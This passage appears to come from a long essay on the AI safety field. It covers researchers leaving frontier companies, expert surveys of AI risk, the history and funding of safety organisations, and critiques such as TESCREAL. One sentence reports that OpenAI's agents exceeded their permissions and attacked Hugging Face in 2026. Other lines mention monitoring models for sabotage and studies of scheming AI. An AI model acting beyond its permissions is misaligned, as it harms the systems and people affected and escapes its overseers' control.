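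Bengio compares the situation with 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the race first. The comparison fits governments better than employees. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. He had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

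Bengio was also recruiting, and wrote that LawZero and organisations like it lacked time and "people like you". LawZero plans to build advanced AI itself because Bengio believes he has a safer way to do it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic once gave much the same reason, though Bengio can reply that LawZero is trying to build a different kind of system.

### The case for staying

Bengio does not condemn those who stay at the companies, and he admits that they have far more information and resources than the public. Resolution's founders concede more, acknowledging that joining a company would have given them access to its models, ready-made security and a view of how the models are trained. They also think that people inside the companies are best placed to solve some problems. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, it too pointed to research that needs frontier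 models and a great deal of computing power. This argument is correct, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it.

An employee's influence inside a company is harder to judge. An employee can find a fault before a model's release and persuade a manager to wait, and if they leave, the company may hire a replacement who worries less. But even the senior leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power they were counting on. Employees can always find a reason in the next day's work to believe that staying is useful, and Bengio now distrusts that kind of reasoning in himself.

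Leaving an AI company can also be influential. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's resignation, and that the heads of frontier AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. However, later resignations will probably attract less notice, and a former employee's knowledge of a company's methods goes out of date within months.

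Whether a researcher should stay at an AI company or leave depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable is adding to the danger that Bengio describes, and can hardly justify this by pointing to a colleague's safety work. Outsiders cannot take over the job of watching unreleased models for signs of sabotage, so it might go undone if the person doing it resigned. The case for leaving is much stronger for a theorist who does not need the newest models. An experienced researcher who left could also supervise some of the many trainees whom the outside groups currently cannot teach.

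Coefficient Giving's staff agree with part of Bengio's advice. They think many people at frontier AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and in 2026 they launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. They also say there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But they want people to leave for a particular project, while Bengio's call applies even to those who have no plan yet.

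### Research without the newest models

A nonprofit of 40 to 80 people can do a good deal of useful work without a frontier company's cooperation.

| Work | What it requires | Can an outside nonprofit do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, proofs and impossibility results | Mathematicians, and AI models on public sale | Yes |
| Experiments on how networks learn | Freely available models and rented computers | Yes, on a small or medium scale |
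| Checking whether a result holds for the newest models | The models, and often details of their training | No, it needs the company's agreement |
| Changing how a company trains its models | The consent of the company's managers | No, it can only persuade them or ask for a law |

Resolution does not plan any large training runs. It will use commercial AI models to help with proofs and run small experiments. These experiments can reveal early that a method fails, but they cannot show that it will work on a much larger system, because new behaviour may appear as models grow. A company that wants help with its newest model can lend it to outside researchers, but Resolution's founders expect that the company will not always be the only one deciding, as happened when the White House intervened in British testing in September.

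LawZero needs more computing power because it wants to build its own system. Its US$216 million is large for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's share sale in November raised about 375 times as much. LawZero cannot expect to keep up with companies that spend such sums on ever larger models. It may not have to if a smaller system can reliably evaluate the plans of a more capable one, which experiments on existing models could begin to test.

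Even a method that works will protect nobody until the companies use it. Irving's career offers some encouragement. He had an important early role at OpenAI and DeepMind in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the main alignment technique. But he did that work inside the companies, which had a commercial reason to adopt it because it made their models more useful. RESI's founders expect a similar incentive to help them. Companies have already delayed some models over safety concerns, so a method that gave firmer assurance without making a model less useful could let them sell it sooner. A company would have much less reason to adopt a method that made its product slower or more expensive, unless a law required it or its competitors had to do the same.

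## How AI researchers went from dismissing the risk to taking it seriously

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) report that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Some members suggested explaining to the public how unlikely these outcomes were, and focusing on problems that researchers could already work on, such as privacy.

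The panel's members wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do, and they expected criminals to use AI in malicious software one day, but they saw no emergency. The biologists of 1975 had just learned to alter genes and had halted some experiments, whereas AI scientists in 2009 openly called their own progress disappointing.

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, none of them from Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's institute. One was Andrew Ng. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Another participant, Peter Stone, chaired the panel that wrote the 2016 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project Horvitz had started. The panel found no cause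 for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. The three best-known dismissals therefore came from overlapping groups of people and were not independent.

### Impossible, distant or a distraction

These statements combine several claims, the boldest being that people will never, or almost certainly never, lose control of AI. The 2009 panel came close to saying this, but its interim report gives little argument for the scientists' "overall comfort". In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had also sat on the panel, polled AAAI's fellows about superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, a quarter said it would never arrive and about two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that someone can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still worry about it.

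Ng's remark about Mars and the Stanford panel's finding were mainly claims about how far off the danger was, since the panel's report covered only the years up to 2030. Russell answered Ng with a different comparison, saying it was as if the human race were already planning to move to Mars and nobody had considered what people would breathe there.

Ng also thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that machines would take. This claim about priorities could be right even if the danger is real and close.

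(Ng's and Etzioni's estimates of distance have aged worst. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were discussing superintelligence as a matter for the next few years.)

### What researchers said in surveys

Researchers were less dismissive when asked to estimate the risk. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The 29 who replied gave, on average, an 8 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. They were too few to represent the field, but they were prominent, and they answered before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

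Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and has run the longest series of such surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the first three in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published at two leading AI conferences and, from 2023, at six publication venues. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. For the second question, respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

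| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

The typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not change between 2016 and 2023, and the average fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. But the median chance researchers gave to an extremely good outcome also fell, from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

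The 2024 survey that Alexander cites against the charge of marketing was the fourth in this series, and Grace's team published its results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents. Alexander also reports that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority, which is close to the 2023 result. Just over half gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, also close to the 2023 share, which was between 41 and 51 per cent depending on the question.

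In 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers about Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, so Ng's objection still had some support. More than half also said that other people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

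### Who answers, and what they hear in the question

About 85 per cent of the people Grace and her colleagues contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The funding is also some reason for suspicion, since it came from two large donors to AI safety, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

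Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had little reason to seek out the survey, and their median was also 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the median, but it is weaker evidence about the average, which a few very high answers can raise.

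Answers can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard debate, when asked nearly the same question before it began, gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from organisations that work on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, several times the typical AI researcher's estimate.

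The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 Grace's team asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question was about AI causing this at any time, 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The share was 41 per cent when the question set a limit of a hundred years, and 51 per cent when the question was specifically about people being unable to control AI. The last result is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a vivid cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

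Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which members of the public gave answers almost a million times smaller after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Researchers are more used to numbers, but one who answers "5 per cent" may still mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". They also have not been shown to be good forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures.

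Another survey seems to contradict this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of replies were about existential risk. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in 10.6 per cent.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than Grace. They put it at 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited). Grace puts it at 4 per cent, counting only those whose answers went into the analysis.

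The two surveys can be reconciled, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The replies to O'Donovan and colleagues were also so varied that no subject accounted for a large share. Existential risk came close behind privacy (4 per cent) and bias (4.5 per cent), and another 4 per cent of replies concerned alignment and control, which were counted separately. The result is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thoughts, but it does not show that they dismiss it.

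### The statements of 2023 and later

The most visible change was that more prominent people would say such things in public. The open letter of 2015 had avoided the word "extinction". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but no leading company stopped.

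In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. Horvitz also signed it, fourteen years after his panel had advised scientists to reassure the public. Sheila McIlraith, another member of that panel, wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Hinton, Bengio and others on managing extreme risks from AI.

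Like the 2015 letter, the sentence did not commit its signatories to any specific action. But in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

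*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

By September the warnings had become more urgent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Researchers in general may also have changed their views on how fast AI should progress. In 2023 Grace's team found that 35 per cent would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly, and 39 per cent if it progressed faster. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,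 Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the gap between the two figures is not an exact measure of the change.

### Those who still disagree

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world well enough to become superintelligent, and that intelligence does not make a machine want to dominate anyone. He also expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, as they did with jet engines. He is right that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, but this does not answer Bostrom, whose paperclip machine takes over because doing so helps it make paperclips. The comparison with jet engines holds only if early AI failures are small enough to learn from.

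Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts about current methods as recently as 2025. The AAAI assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers to review the state of the field (AAAI, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a related survey of 475 people, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human abilities. Progress in 2026 has made this view harder to defend, though companies have changed their methods as well as scaling them up.

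In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a capable system does not automatically gain power. Companies and governments decide how much to let it do, and they usually adopt new technology over decades, as factories did with electricity. This is a useful correction to arguments that assume intelligence leads directly to control of the world. It applies less well to systems that exceed their permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

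### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, objected that it ignored people whom AI was already harming. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken on a mass scale and the concentration of power in a few companies. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, and want policymakers to deal with risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

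Part of the objection is a testable prediction about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested it in three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which remained the greater concern.

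Surveys also suggest that researchers take the risk seriously. In a 2023 survey by Grace's team, 86 per cent of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and most gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. When the team asked how much priority safety research should get, it included research on bias among the examples for half of those asked, which made no difference to their answers.

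Superintelligence and discrimination can still compete for money and staff inside an institution, even if they do not compete in readers' minds. A minister has a limited number of officials, and a donor cannot spend the same money on both subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, dropped its work on bias and kept its work on loss of control, though ministers were responding more to a change in politics than to warnings of extinction.

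### How many people work on it

The number of people working on the problem is another measure of how seriously the field takes it. In a public count in 2025, one person estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. Their estimate for 2022 was 400. The 2025 count lists 67 active technical organisations, a number that had grown by about 24 per cent a year.

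At 24 per cent a year, the number of organisations doubles about every 3.2 years. Technical staff grew more slowly, at 21 per cent a year, which means doubling in about 3.6 years. The rise from 400 to 1,100 people implies doubling in only 2.1 years, but the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier list had missed. If we work backwards from the 2025 list using its own growth rates (21 per cent for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest), we get roughly 570 people in 2022, which means the whole field was doubling in a little over three years.

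Readers of the count found several other faults:

- It assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind therefore counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes early numbers too high and growth too slow. One reader who was active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the field, where the count implied about 50.
- The staff numbers are guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were too low, and people who work on safety only part of the time are easy to miss.
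- The compiler had raised the estimates for past years each time, which led one reader to suspect that the latest total was also too low, by a third to a half.
- One organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The compiler removed the duplicate.

Even a doubled total would be small compared with the roughly 690,900 full-time jobs that Britain alone had in green industries in 2023. The AI companies were also growing faster. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of the field even as their subject became more respectable.

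### Arguments or machines?

Bart Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz, recalls in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributes this first change of mood mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for planning and reasoning that assumed somebody would supply a description of the world, and now a program could produce one from a camera. Selman also mentions the money that companies such as Google and Facebook were spending, but no book, argument or institute.

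Later changes of mind fit this account. ChatGPT's abilities convinced Bengio that the danger was close. Hinton said in 2023 that he had expected AI to need another 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but no longer did. The surveys also show a shift around this time. The expected date for machines that outperform people at everything moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

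The share of surveyed researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 49 to 68 per cent between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Their expected date for advanced AI hardly moved in that time, so a sudden fear that superintelligence was near cannot explain the rise. During the same years, Russell opened his centre, the Future of Life Institute's first grants reached university departments, and safety papers became common at AI conferences. The organisations may therefore have contributed to the change. Ordinary failures of deployed systems could have had the same effect, and nobody asked respondents why they had changed their minds.

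The organisations also shaped what people worried about. Someone impressed by a chatbot who had never met the idea that humanity might lose control of its successors might have worried only about jobs or cheating in exams. Another such idea was the intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel had thought very unlikely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at frontier AI companies, who could see how much of their own work the models were already doing. Good had published the argument for an intelligence explosion sixty years earlier, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept it in circulation while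 most of the field ignored it.

When prominent researchers became worried, existing organisations gave them public statements to sign. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement two months later. Without these organisations, Hinton and Bengio would probably still have spoken out, but separately, and it would have been easier to dismiss each of them as an eccentric.

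The two causes are also hard to separate because some of the same people were behind both, as OpenAI's founders were.

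## What the organisations have in common and where they differ

Fourteen of the main organisations appear below in order of founding. For the companies, the fourth column names early investors.

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | First donors or investors | Who can remove its leaders or close it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now MIRI | 2000 | Nonprofit | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Its board | Campaigning against superintelligence |
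| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Part of Oxford University | James Martin | The university and its philosophy faculty | Closed in 2024 |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Company, owned by Google since 2014 | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and others | Google | Frontier AI company |
| CSER | 2012 | Part of Cambridge University | Tallinn | The university | Open |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Nonprofit | Tallinn, then Musk | Its board | Campaigning |
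| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit at first, now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Musk and others | The nonprofit's directors | Frontier AI company |
| CHAI | 2016 | Part of the University of California, Berkeley | Mainly Open Philanthropy | The university | Open |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Tallinn and others | Its board, most of whose members the Trust can choose | Frontier AI company with public shareholders |
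| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | Its board | Studying AI control |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | Its board | Research and campaigning |
| METR | 2023 | Nonprofit, formerly a team at ARC | Donors to the Audacious Project | Its board | Evaluating models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Part of a government department | British taxpayers | Ministers | Evaluating models |
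| LawZero | 2025 | Nonprofit | Future of Life Institute, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and others | Its board | Building Scientist AI |
| Resolution | 2026 | Nonprofit | Coefficient Giving | Its board | Hiring |

### Organisations that left little trace

Founding such an organisation is riskier than it looks from these fourteen, of which only one, Bostrom's institute, has closed. The institute published a final report, and many of its former staff have talked to journalists, but a small group can close without a report or interviews when its leader changes jobs. The public count of safety staff from 2025 includes one such case, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, which the computer scientist Sam Bowman started in 2022. It had about five people and closed in 2024, by which time Bowman was working at Anthropic.

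The list comes from a search with an AI tool, followed by visits to the groups' websites, so it probably leaves out groups that had taken their websites down. It contains 14 technical groups founded in 2022, and only the one at New York University had closed three years later. Generous donors may have kept some of the others open, but the list has probably missed some closures too.

Founders who never raised any money are even harder to trace. The FTX Future Fund turned down more than 1,600 applications in a single round, some of which were presumably for new organisations. Because all fourteen groups found a donor, the patterns among them cannot show how they differ from groups that did not.

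### A few donors, and founders who knew one another

Tallinn, Musk or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped fund the start of ten of the fourteen organisations. The success of those ten in raising money is therefore better evidence of what three donors thought than of how widely people believed in the work. METR and the British institute are exceptions. MIRI began with money from one couple and later attracted hundreds of small donors, but Moskovitz's gift in 2026 was more than five times what about 350 people had given in its latest fundraiser.

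Four of the seven organisations founded since 2021 had a founder from another organisation in the table: Anthropic, Redwood, METR and Resolution. The links extend to the people who oversee the organisations. Neil Shah, who chairs Anthropic's Trust, used to be a managing director of GiveWell, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Some founders came from outside the group. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety straight after his doctorate, and Bengio came to LawZero from academia.

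Hiring acquaintances saves time. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team, explains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he has to vet a stranger but can simply message someone he knows. But colleagues who share friends and assumptions may not notice a mistake they all make. Transformer quotes researchers who compare some studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to the community the article criticises.

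These people share friends and donors but do not all agree on strategy. *aog's Shortform* describes two influential clusters. One, around MIRI, expects disaster and wants to stop AI development. The other, which includes Redwood, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports interviews with 17 experts, and a commenter noticed that their complaints about the field seemed to come from two camps. Some wanted the field to be less insular and less extreme, while others wanted it to keep further away from the AI companies.

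### Changes of purpose

Several of the older organisations changed their purpose within ten years. Yudkowsky gave up on accelerating AI, Bostrom's staff dropped human enhancement, and the Future of Life Institute moved from grantmaking to campaigning. Redwood changed its main line of research after about two years. CHAI is the clearest exception, since its researchers have worked from the beginning on how machines can learn human values.

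Changing course is not necessarily a failure. Donors who give unrestricted funding are partly paying for researchers to follow the evidence, and MIRI would have been worse if Yudkowsky had kept trying to build a superintelligence he had come to fear. OpenAI's change from a charity into a company is harder to defend in this way, because it came from a shortage of money rather than from evidence that having investors makes AI safer.

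### What universities and companies offered

His university's name helped Bostrom to be heard, but his faculty controlled whom he could hire. The same arrangement caused much less trouble at Berkeley, where Russell's researchers resembled the rest of the department. How well a centre fits its host therefore seems to matter more than whether it has one.

Universities have also become more welcoming to alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". By 2025 the subject was attracting plenty of students, and applications to the MATS fellowship had risen about twentyfold in three years. By then, computing power and pay were bigger obstacles than respectability. Training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about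 a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Companies could pay for both chips and staff, but their managers also cared how research made the company look. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people began, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may block. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC, felt fairly well insulated from this pressure, but doubts that avoiding it would be as easy today. The main benefit of working at a company is access to its models, but some company researchers told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

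### How the community reproduces itself

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) examines how people concerned with AI safety keep their community going. It looks at four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began the work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to make a small, close-knit group much more influential.

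The researchers conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. The community's activities support one another, and the people who teach newcomers which problems matter can later judge their answers. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company and read safety papers on the community's forum.

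Ahmed gave a further example in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). She said that some computer science professors used FTX money to take a term off from teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant, without asking what its donors hoped to achieve. She also met people in effective altruism clothing who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

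This describes the field's growth well, and MIRI's history of recruiting through LessWrong fits the description closely. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusual. Economists also train their own students, review one another's papers and award one another prizes, so it is more informative to ask whether outsiders check the results.

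In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) took a first look at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. The test is also demanding, because a new paper can seldom cite someone else's replication of it. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations seriously. Navaie plans a larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second person checking his classifications.

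Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, and their answers give some of the reasons for the lack of outside checking. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo gave a better reason when he told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

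### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

Researchers on AI ethics study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and many have objected to the attention given to extinction. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often ethics researchers write papers with safety researchers. They used lists of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They called an author "pure" if all the keywords in that person's papers came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise.

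Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about 51 per cent if pure authors had chosen partners at random. The separation is less complete than this suggests, because the calculation appears to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of those with at least two papers. The published percentages fit together exactly if mixed authors are excluded. For every 100 collaborations between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent.

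Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, and they conclude that contact depends on a few people. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most research networks have a few very well-connected members, so this result is almost no evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Their measure of distance is more informative, since 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

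The study covers only conference papers. Many of the organisations in the table publish on their own websites or on LessWrong, and their staff may be more isolated than the conference authors.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, including some from organisations such as MIRI, METR and Redwood. Ethics researchers wrote most about discrimination, and safety researchers about badly specified or poorly understood systems. Yet the texts became more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers. Researchers in both fields now worry about unreliable benchmarks, systems nobody can explain and weak regulation. Some of the recent similarity may come from authors using the same AI writing tools.

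The two studies are compatible, since people can take up similar problems without working together. Fairness and safety researchers could also have ended up with different colleagues without disliking each other, because their fields began differently. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces fairness research partly to journalists' discovery of racial bias in software used for decisions about jailing people before trial. Fairness researchers soon had their own conference. Safety researchers started from the fear of losing control of advanced AI and met at workshops or in laboratories.

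### Gebru and Torres's critique

Some ethics researchers do have a deeper objection. In a 2024 paper in the same issue of *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the people trying to build artificial general intelligence have inherited a harmful set of ideologies. They call the set TESCREAL, after its seven members:

- Transhumanism
- Extropianism, which favours settling space and creating minds very unlike ours
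- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon
- Cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- Rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument of Gebru and Torres, who draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. They trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and connect the other six ideologies to transhumanism. They say the same discriminatory attitudes survive, for example in a preoccupation with IQ. They also compare the movement to a religion, because it promises paradise if people build AI correctly and doom if they do not.

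Gebru and Torres think these beliefs have practical consequences. They consider any attempt to build a system meant to do everything unsafe from the start, because nobody can write a complete set of tests for it, whereas engineers can test a system designed for one purpose. Companies then describe themselves as protecting humanity, which helps them "to evade accountability", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the critique, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

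Much of the history is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky met among the Extropians, DeepMind's founders found an investor through the Singularity Summit, and *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and knows it well. But Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies we almost certainly would not be talking about artificial general intelligence. That is doubtful, because the scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s already hoped for machines with human abilities, as Dean and colleagues note.

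In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label may help newcomers notice an assumption shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will decide much of the future. Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

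Brennan also thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years does not need longtermism to worry about it, since most of the victims would be people alive today. Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, even agrees with Yudkowsky about what governments should do. Another reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the comparison with religion to Torres and Gebru themselves, tracing their language to twentieth-century theology.

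An idea's origins cannot show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers of every political view now use. Likewise, whether a superintelligence would resist correction is a question about machines, and Bengio came to fear that it would without having been part of any of the seven movements. Origins matter more to the question of whose values an AI should serve. People who propose to answer that for everyone should expect questions about their prejudices, and Bostrom's old email gave critics a good reason to ask them.

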